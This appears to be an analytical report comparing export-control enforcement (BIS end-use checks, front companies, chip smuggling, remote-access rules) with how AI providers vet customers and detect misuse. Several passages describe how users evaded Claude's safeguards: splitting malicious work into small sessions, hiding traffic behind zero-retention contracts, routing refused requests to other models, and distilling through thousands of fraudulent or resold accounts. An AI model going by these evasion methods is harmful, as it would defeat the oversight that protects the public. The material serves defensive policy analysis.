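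The State Department's checks on weapons exports illustrate the problem. The department rated 27 percent of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The rate for Europe fell from 41.4 to 22 percent in a year, while the rate for South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 percent. European buyers' conduct is unlikely to have improved that much in a year. With only about 350 cases worldwide, the choice of which cases to check could easily produce such swings.

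BIS could estimate how common diversion is by checking a random sample of shipments from a defined group, such as licensed exports of chipmaking tools. If buyers diverted 1 percent of them, 300 random checks would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding no diversion, assuming that inspectors recognised it when they saw it. A clean result would be good evidence that the true rate was below 1 percent. Three hundred checks is about a sixth of the number BIS completed in fiscal 2025. Inspectors would have to make fewer visits to buyers that already looked suspicious, which is a serious drawback for a small inspection force.

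Random checks would still not measure deterrence, because some buyers may behave honestly out of fear of a visit, and the results would show only their favourable ratings. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

### What the auditors found in BIS's files

The first problem was targeting. The auditors interviewed eight specialists. Most did not indicate that they used BIS's annual strategy, and one was unfamiliar with it. One specialist searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None had carried out a risk assessment. They worked largely with manual searches and spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack".

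Record-keeping was also poor. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 157 of the Russia-related checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the case management system. Staff later produced more documents for 79 of these. For seven checks, they could find no documents, not even the trip report.

The follow-up failures are harder to excuse, because BIS had already paid for the visits. Specialists opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. They never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list, and they added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days. One company that was supposed to be receiving goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not respond to the request for a check. The officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover.

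The June audit found similar problems with the China and Hong Kong verifications. Of the 642 that BIS had approved, 99 were still open in the system after months or years. Nobody had carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Specialists had failed to close the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reports that BIS management learned of the 99 cases only through the audit. The software cannot send reminders, so supervisors had to check the cases one by one.

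BIS agreed with both recommendations in the June audit, which called for closer monitoring and regular reports to the head of enforcement. It rejected the conclusion that it had not acted adequately on China, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. It also attributed the weaknesses to the previous administration. But an audit in 2020 had already found that specialists used different selection methods and that checks had been left open for years, so the problems have persisted under more than one set of managers.

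BIS accepted four of the May audit's six recommendations. It said a study of the cost of better software would be redundant because work on new tools was under way. It also refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, saying a fixed number might make officers rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets annual targets for checks.

BIS is right that a quota can encourage quick and superficial visits. But a shortage of officers abroad does not explain the missing follow-up, because adding a name to a watch list does not require travel to Hong Kong.

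### Reading queries instead of visiting

An AI provider can avoid several of these difficulties. It can examine activity on its own computers without a foreign government's permission and without warning the customer. Software can examine every query, so the provider is not limited to a tiny sample.

Anthropic describes using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect harmful requests and evaluate the model's answers before or after delivery. It also describes tools that summarise large volumes of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns across them.

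The sampling formula now favours the inspector. Suppose a harmful project takes 200 queries and a classifier has a 1 percent chance of flagging each one. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. This assumes the chances are independent, which they may not be, because a customer who has learned to phrase one request innocently can probably do the same with the next 199.

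False alarms build up in the same way. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless query in 10,000, about 2 percent of honest customers will receive at least one flag over 200 queries.

Monitoring also continues after a customer gains access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a user in China who built software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, which a single inspection at the start would have missed.

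In another case, a group in northern Yemen used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to work out why it had apparently failed. A seller of electronic parts would rarely learn that much about what a buyer was doing.

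### What a provider cannot see

Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep their queries. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want one. A classifier can still examine a query as it arrives, but investigators cannot read it later.

Anthropic found users exploiting this. In May 2026 its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the operator returned within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention arrangements.

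Access through a cloud company can split the evidence differently. The cloud company may open the account, send the bill and hold the logs. Depending on the contract, the model's developer may see queries without the customer's name, or no queries at all. The cloud company knows the name but may employ nobody who would recognise missile guidance software. The developer is then rather like BIS in China before October 2022, because somebody else decides whether it can inspect. The developer could offer its strongest models only through cloud companies that run agreed checks and share the alerts.

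The two-step policy would also suit customers with zero-retention contracts. A provider could treat a customer it cannot examine as unverified and offer it only the ordinary models. If the customer wanted restricted abilities, it would have 60 days to accept monitoring, such as the kind Anthropic plans to run inside customers' own infrastructure. Unlike a Chinese company waiting for its government, the customer could usually end the restriction itself.

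Splitting up a task can get it past safeguards even when the provider keeps every record. One Iranian user built spying software by presenting the work as a series of ordinary web-development jobs. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the user spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen for European dual-use goods. His requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier names each looked ordinary. But he also had Claude write briefings to his director that described the arrangement as a way around European trade controls, so anyone who read the briefings alongside the quotes would have understood the purpose.

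Investigators can make that connection only if they can link the conversations. Anthropic identified nine accounts involved in a Russian drone project and found that eight contained only ordinary freelance work. Linking is harder when a customer uses several providers. The chikungunya platform's developer built a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so neither company would have had the full record. Providers can partly address this by sharing findings, as Anthropic says it did with the affected laboratories.

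AI providers mostly cannot see what customers do with a model's answers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local computers with other AI models. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further engineering help, but the service could keep using the platform.

Sometimes an AI provider can't see the harm even while the customer is using the model. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI characters, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks, on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service because the deception was in the advertising, which did not appear in the conversations.

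For such cases, a provider would need to look at the customer's product or premises, much as an export control officer does. It could not do this for a million accounts, but it could try out a large customer's app or visit some of the laboratories with access to restricted biology abilities.

### What misuse reports leave out

Anthropic's September report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. Like BIS's targeted checks, these cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how often.

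The cases also include only people whom Anthropic noticed. Readers cannot tell how many similar projects escaped detection, or how many innocent customers lost their accounts. A longer report next year could mean more misuse, better detection or more willingness to publish. Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's judgement about who was behind an account, since it holds most of the evidence.

Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards and restricted access may have kept dangerous users away. The people able to misuse those models may also be better at hiding it.

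Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count is more informative than a list of the worst cases, but it leaves out any institution that successfully disguised itself.

A provider could also do the random sampling that BIS can hardly afford. Suppose one account in 10,000 is involved in serious misuse. A random sample of 30,000 accounts would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such account. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, which a large AI company could easily pay for. The company would need a bigger sample to estimate the rate of misuse with any precision, and reviewers would still miss well-disguised projects. They would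 also read the conversations of tens of thousands of people who had done nothing suspicious, so the company would first have to remove names and other personal details.

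## Front companies, middlemen and resold accounts

The exporter separately checks a buyer's name, its purpose and where it keeps the goods. Smugglers try to prepare a convincing answer to each check, usually by using a front company, which buys in its own name to hide the real end user. People whom an AI company refuses to serve do something similar when they use an account someone else opened.

### How goods reach the wrong buyer

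Suppose a missile factory on the Entity List wants American vacuum pumps. A trading company in a third country orders them, saying they are for a food-packaging plant. The pump manufacturer ships them to the warehouse of the trading company, which resells them under a new invoice in its own name, a step called re-invoicing. A freight company then carries them to the missile factory. The papers for this second shipment describe a sale between two foreign firms and need not mention the pump manufacturer.

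Each stage gets past a different check:

| Stage | Check it defeats | What can still expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer with a clean name | Restricted-party screening | Managers, owners or an address shared with a listed company |
| A civilian cover purpose | Red flags about the product's fit; the end-use certificate | A quantity or specification that the purpose does not require |
| A consignee in a third country | Licence rules that depend on the destination | No premises there that could use the goods |
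| A new invoice | Customs and bank checks on the second sale | Serial numbers, or payments that match the first sale |
| Onward shipment | Post-shipment verification, if the visitor comes too late | Missing goods, or goods that turn up elsewhere |

The manufacturer sees only the first invoice and customs officers at the final destination see only the second, so the trading company is often the only party that has both. If the order raises no red flag and the destination needs no licence, neither the seller nor an official has much reason to visit the packaging plant.

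### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist (not the Humayun Khan who wanted the spark gaps), showed how long such an arrangement can last. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges, tubes that spin fast enough to separate lighter uranium atoms from slightly heavier ones. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought many of those parts in Europe, often through middlemen.

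From the late 1980s the network also sold centrifuge technology to other countries, including Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan order, a factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts. Its stated customer was Gulf Technical Industries, a trading company in Dubai. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, had arranged the deal. The Malaysian police reported in February 2004 that the factory's owner, Scomi, had treated the contract as ordinary business and believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

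The scheme faced few checks because Malaysia had no general law on dual-use exports until 2010. The factory did not have to apply for a dual-use licence or find out where the parts would go after Dubai.

Intelligence work exposed the deal. American and British agencies had been watching the network, and Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later said he had passed information to the CIA. In October 2003 the owner of the *BBC China*, a German ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials found containers of centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme two months later, and its disclosures helped inspectors trace other suppliers.

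Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and received a pardon. He later retracted the confession, and no court tried him for running the network. The evidence against him therefore consists of Libya's disclosures, the inspectors' findings and the parts themselves.

### Electronics for Russia

The United States and its allies sharply restricted exports of electronics to Russia after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but American chips continued to appear in Russian weapons. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, focuses on four manufacturers whose products investigators had repeatedly found in those weapons: AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. The subcommittee requested data on exports to Russia and to ten other places, including Armenia, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan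 and Turkey, where companies had helped, or might have helped, Russia obtain chips.

Some countries with known middlemen greatly increased their imports of American chips in 2022 and 2023. BIS made few end-use checks there, which the subcommittee's staff blamed on a lack of money. More checks might have caught some of the trade, but chips are much harder to follow than spark gaps because manufacturers sell them in huge numbers through distributors, and the same cheap component may work in both a missile and a washing machine.

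The case of Maxim Marchenko, a Russian citizen living in Hong Kong, follows the usual pattern. According to prosecutors, he and his partners bought American micro-displays through several Hong Kong shell companies and told sellers that the displays were for electron microscopes used in medical research. The real customers were in Russia, and such displays can also be used in rifle scopes and night-vision goggles. The shell companies sent more than $1.6 million to the United States between May 2022 and August 2023. Marchenko pleaded guilty in 2024 to money laundering and smuggling and was sentenced to three years in prison.

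Putting a middleman on a list does not end the trade if another company can take over its orders. BIS's private supplier-list letters were one response. For the electronics and other goods that Russia most wants, BIS also urges exporters to check buyers on the website of the Trade Integrity Project, an initiative of a British research group. The site names companies in third countries that have shipped such goods to Russia since 2023, according to public trade data. BIS recommends the site alongside the government's lists because those lists leave out many of the middlemen. But a company appears in the trade data only after it has shipped something, so the site will not name a newly registered one.

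In June 2024 BIS added eight Hong Kong addresses to the Entity List to try to catch shell companies using new names. Companies linked to those addresses had been sending goods to Russia. A smuggler can rent another office, but that takes more effort than choosing another name, and an exporter can spot a listed address even on a company's first order.

Much of the evidence about this trade comes from the battlefield. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons, and other groups have examined components recovered in Ukraine. A manufacturer's markings can prove that a chip reached Russia, but investigators get this evidence only after the missile has been fired. They also cannot tell which middleman sold the chip unless the manufacturer can match the markings to a particular delivery.

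### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men associated with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, while the accusations against Liaw and Chang remain unproven.

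Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified as Company-1, to order servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, and a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. False documents allegedly presented Company-1 as the end user, and nobody had a licence to send the servers to China.

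Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a conspiracy to export all of them to China. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That would be about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years.

As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Prosecutors accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. The compliance team was apparently right to check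 whether Company-1 could house the servers, but colleagues with an interest in the sales allegedly helped to falsify the evidence.

The defendants are also accused of filling warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas meant to satisfy Super Micro's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the dummies. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. The indictment also alleges that Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026).

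An inspector who counts boxes and compares serial numbers could easily approve a warehouse of replica servers. Switching on a few servers chosen at random would be a better test, because a replica cannot run a program. The inspector might also ask why a buyer would leave expensive servers in storage while newer chips made them less valuable.

Prosecutors did not explain what first led them to the scheme when they announced the charges, so the case is poor evidence that any particular check works. Investigators did later obtain a record from the warehouse cameras, which the defendants presumably had not meant to leave.

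On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026) and still denied the charges when *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reported Sun's plea. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors first announced the case. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, though court records would be better evidence of the date.

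On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. It alleges that some of the diversion was on behalf of the company Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

The original indictment does not charge Super Micro, as the company emphasised in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). The company has cut ties with the three men, and its chief executive has argued that they deceived the company too. Its independent directors opened an investigation that also covers its export compliance programme.

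In a separate case, a check seems to have stopped the sale. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a defendant named English ordered servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The maker of the chips for 600 of them tried to verify the Thai end user in early February 2024 and could not, and the purchase fell through. In April, English allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers using a second Thai company and a signed end-user certification, but that deal also failed. The charges are unproven, but they suggest that a smuggler can find a replacement front within a couple of months of losing the first.

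### Accounts used to copy a model

A company can use an American AI model without smuggling a server. One possible use is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distil them to acquire abilities that would otherwise take more time and money to develop.

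In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which it does not offer in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Those totals average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer might reach that number in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations sent through hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data.

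Investigators found the campaigns by linking accounts through their internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same people on their own services.

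Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This gave investigators an unusually good view of what the customer wanted.

Outsiders cannot easily check these attributions because Anthropic holds the logs, and Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the allegations.

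In September 2026, a US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" (2026), named the same three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' AI development.

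Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3 but not for the original R1, which was released months earlier. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account to use it. These problems do not disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be cautious about the claims about individual models.

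China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to its own scientific strength, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

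The commerce ministry's defence of distillation does not address how the companies got access. A company can apply a legitimate training method to answers it obtained through false accounts. For customer vetting, the accounts matter more than the training method, because a weapons laboratory could use the same accounts for something else.

### The market in resold access

Many of these accounts belong to resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass customers' requests to an American model through their own accounts. Their customers include people in countries that AI companies do not serve, people who want to hide their identity, and people who want a lower price. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation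 harder to notice.

In 2026, researchers at Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined some of the smaller services and found discounts of 70 to 90 percent on subscription prices. One service, Poison Claude, advertised access at 5 to 15 percent of the official price per token. It said it could charge so little because it pooled accounts that came with free credits, such as the $100 that Amazon's cloud business offered new customers. Another, Ecomagent, said it relied on credits for start-ups.

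Poison Claude's operators mistakenly left a page open to anyone, and it showed 881 users, 872 of them active. Ecomagent left a similar page open, which showed fewer than 1,000. Okta found more than half a dozen services and believed they were a small fraction of the market, so these numbers do not give a useful estimate of its total size.

A model's provider would see the reseller's accounts rather than these customers. Poison Claude accepted cryptocurrency, and Okta notes that many such services do not ask for personal information. If the service also hides the customer's internet address, the provider has little evidence of who wrote a request except the request itself. The reseller is therefore in much the same position as the trading company with both invoices.

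Resellers can also misuse their position as middlemen. They can read every prompt that passes through, and some may deliver a cheaper model than the one they advertised. They may also save the conversations and sell them as training data. An AI developer could then distil a model from the conversations of thousands of ordinary customers without opening an account itself. Closing the accounts of people who are deliberately distilling would not stop this.

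Some resold accounts come from fraudulent sign-ups. Okta studied one AI video company whose free trial attracted more than 105,000 suspicious sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta also found a seller charging $40 for an account on that service, but the seller had a history of defrauding customers.

Okta recommends requiring new users to register a passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. It had not seen passkeys in any of the sign-up fraud campaigns it tracked. Okta sells passkey support, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. It acknowledges that passkeys will not stop a determined person from creating an account. They would mainly make it harder to create thousands of accounts with a program.

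People setting up fraudulent accounts also exploit programmes that offer generous terms to particular groups. Anthropic found that they most often used those for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. A fake start-up, like a food-packaging plant that orders vacuum pumps it does not need, gives the seller an innocent explanation for the purchase.

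### Replacing a front and tracing the next one

The two kinds of diversion differ most in how quickly a new front can replace an old one:

| | Goods bought through a front company | A model used through someone else's account |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a new front | A registered company, an address and enough credibility to place an order, often over weeks or months | An email address, a means of payment and sometimes an identity document, often within minutes |
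| Traces | Invoices, bank transfers, freight records and serial numbers, usually spread across several countries | Queries, payment details, timing and internet addresses, many of them on the provider's computers |
| Links between fronts | Shared managers, premises, freight companies or bank accounts | Shared cards, devices, network equipment or patterns of requests |
| After discovery | Officials may recover some goods, and the rest may eventually need repair | The provider can stop further answers but cannot recover the earlier ones |

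An AI provider can make fraudulent accounts less profitable by closing them sooner or making them more expensive to open. If an account costs *c* to set up and supplies *q* answers before the provider closes it, the front adds *c*/*q* to the cost of each answer.

Suppose an account costs $10 to set up and supplies 670 answers, about the average in Anthropic's three cases. Set-up then adds about 1.5 cents per answer, or $240,000 for 16 million answers. If the provider closes accounts after a tenth as many answers, the added cost rises to 15 cents per answer. If stricter identity checks also raise the set-up cost to $200, the added cost rises to about $3 per answer, or nearly $48 million in total. The set-up costs are invented, but the example shows that early detection and identity checks work better together than alone, because their effects on cost multiply.

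These costs would deter a company that needs millions of answers much more than a person who needs ten. For that person, restrictions on the most hazardous abilities matter more than the price of a new front company.

A provider can also reduce the value of a large network by linking its accounts. Suppose a reseller pays for 20,000 accounts with 500 cards, or 40 accounts per card. If the provider catches one account on each of 50 cards, it can find all 2,000 accounts that use those cards. An exporter seldom has this advantage, because two front companies may buy from different manufacturers, use different banks and keep records in different countries. BIS can connect some of them through shipping data, which is partly how it compiled its warnings about middlemen serving Russia.

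The advisory recommends looking for customers who use far more than is normal for their subscription, or who immediately reach the usage limit on a new account. The agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers that combine several models to compare what they see. This matters because some customers, according to the advisory, switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

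A shared card or internet address does not prove that two accounts belong to the same operation, since colleagues and users of the same privacy service share them too. Even when accounts do come from a reseller, some of the users may be students who wanted a cheap subscription. A provider could reasonably close all of a reseller's accounts for breaking its terms, but it should not record every user as a suspected distiller.

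A seller can sometimes reduce the harm even after the wrong customer has placed an order. PerkinElmer disabled Asher Karni's spark gaps before they shipped, so they could not work as detonators when they reached Pakistan. Similarly, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could protect a model while investigators continue to watch the accounts.

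The method is riskier with a hosted model than it was with the spark gaps. Federal agents already had good evidence about Karni's order, whereas software may flag an honest customer by mistake. A hospital or engineering firm might then rely on answers that the provider had secretly made worse. A provider could limit the danger by changing only features that matter mainly for training, such as how fully a model explains its reasoning, and leaving the facts and final answer alone.

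## Whether using a model remotely counts as an export

An AI company that closes a reseller's accounts is enforcing its own terms of service. Export law might not apply, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) control goods, software and technology, and BIS has long regarded remote use of a computer as a service. In June 2026 the US government took a different view of two AI models, and both became unavailable to all users within hours.

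### What BIS told cloud companies

A BIS advisory opinion is a written answer to a question about how the rules apply. In one issued in January 2009, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR. It took the same position in a 2014 opinion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In a 2011 opinion, BIS found that a cloud company does not need a deemed-export licence just because foreign employees maintain the servers that hold its customers' data. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

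Suppose an American company sells a controlled program for designing vacuum pumps. If an engineer in Lahore downloads it, the company has exported software to Pakistan. The engineer could design the same pump by running the program on the company's server in Virginia, but then the company would have exported nothing, as long as the engineer received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

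The distinction exists because a licence gives permission to move an item, and in the second case the item stays in Virginia. But the distinction also meant that a Chinese company could rent time on advanced chips it was not allowed to buy.

The condition about controlled technology is harder to apply to a language model than to a pump program. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. If a model wrote out a detailed method for making a controlled centrifuge part and sent it to Lahore, the answer might be an export even though using the model was not. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has raised this possibility, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under this theory, a provider would have to classify individual answers instead of the whole model. Much of what a model repeats from textbooks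 would not be controlled, because the EAR exempt published information.

Some rules, such as Treasury sanctions, apply to services even when nothing is exported. Another part of the EAR also forbids Americans to knowingly support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence bodies without a licence, whether or not they supply an item. A provider that knew a customer was using its model to design a missile for one of these programmes could break that rule while complying with all three advisory opinions.

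### Asking cloud companies to identify their customers

In their 2023 paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed instead that cloud companies identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, much as banks identify account holders. The government would set the threshold, and the companies would keep records and report customers above it. Officials could then restrict one worrying customer without banning chip sales to a whole country.

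The threshold makes these checks much more practical than vetting every chatbot user, because few organisations rent that much computing power. But some leading AI developers run their own data centres and have no outside supplier to check them. A customer might also stay under the threshold by renting from several companies, unless those companies or the government compared records.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines in January 2024. It would have applied to American companies that rent out computers on which customers run their own software. These companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, contact details, payment information and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or substantially controlled it. Foreign resellers of their services would have had to run similar checks. The companies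 would also have had to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed an order on identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden signed an order on reporting AI training in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the reporting duty lost its main legal basis and the identity checks remained only a proposal.

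BIS has since made customer vetting a condition of licensing certain advanced chips for China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the recipient must screen its remote users to keep out unauthorised parties, and a qualified laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The screening condition gives BIS leverage over the recipient, which might lose its supply of chips, but BIS would depend on a company in China to turn away Chinese customers.

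None of these measures would necessarily identify someone who types questions into a chatbot. If an AI company rents computers from a cloud company, the cloud company's customer is the AI company, not the person using the chatbot.

### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came closer to regulating AI models themselves. It required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights. As Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains, the requirement applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and covered every destination.

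A developer would have needed to consider this control before copying its weights to a data centre in another country or giving them to a foreign partner. Answering queries from that country would have been different, because the weights would not have moved.

BIS did not enforce the control and formally removed it in November 2026. There is still a good argument for treating a transfer of weights as an export, because the recipient gets the whole working model and can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that access to weights is probably a release of technology, but that access to a model's answers probably is not.

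### Megaspeed and the rented chips

BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to its branch in another country. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that BIS restated this requirement in guidance about a year after it dropped the Diffusion Rule, a move that had left exporters unsure what still applied. The guidance did not tell data centres to stop using chips they already had.

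If a Singaporean company instead rented its chips to Chinese customers over the internet, the 2009 opinion suggested that the customers had received a service.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that separated from a Chinese gaming business in 2023, drew attention to this gap. It quickly became one of the largest buyers of Nvidia's AI chips in Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

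The suspicions about Megaspeed involve both shipping restricted chips into China without a licence and letting a Chinese company use chips in Malaysia. Unlicensed shipments were already illegal, and the new indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that some of the servers diverted to China were for Megaspeed and its customers. Giving a Chinese company the use of chips in Malaysia was much easier to defend legally. An inspector who found every chip at its declared address could have ruled out diversion to China but would not have learned who was using the chips.

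### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, BIS brought large-scale renting under a licence requirement. The agency's announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

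The licence requirement applies to anyone who has knowledge that advanced chips will go into a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. It covers reexports and transfers as well as exports. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

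989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or only about 330 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

This limit is low for training a leading model. At 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the old control on model weights. But the limit is high enough not to affect ordinary business computing. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent out 750 of them to Chinese companies without reaching it.

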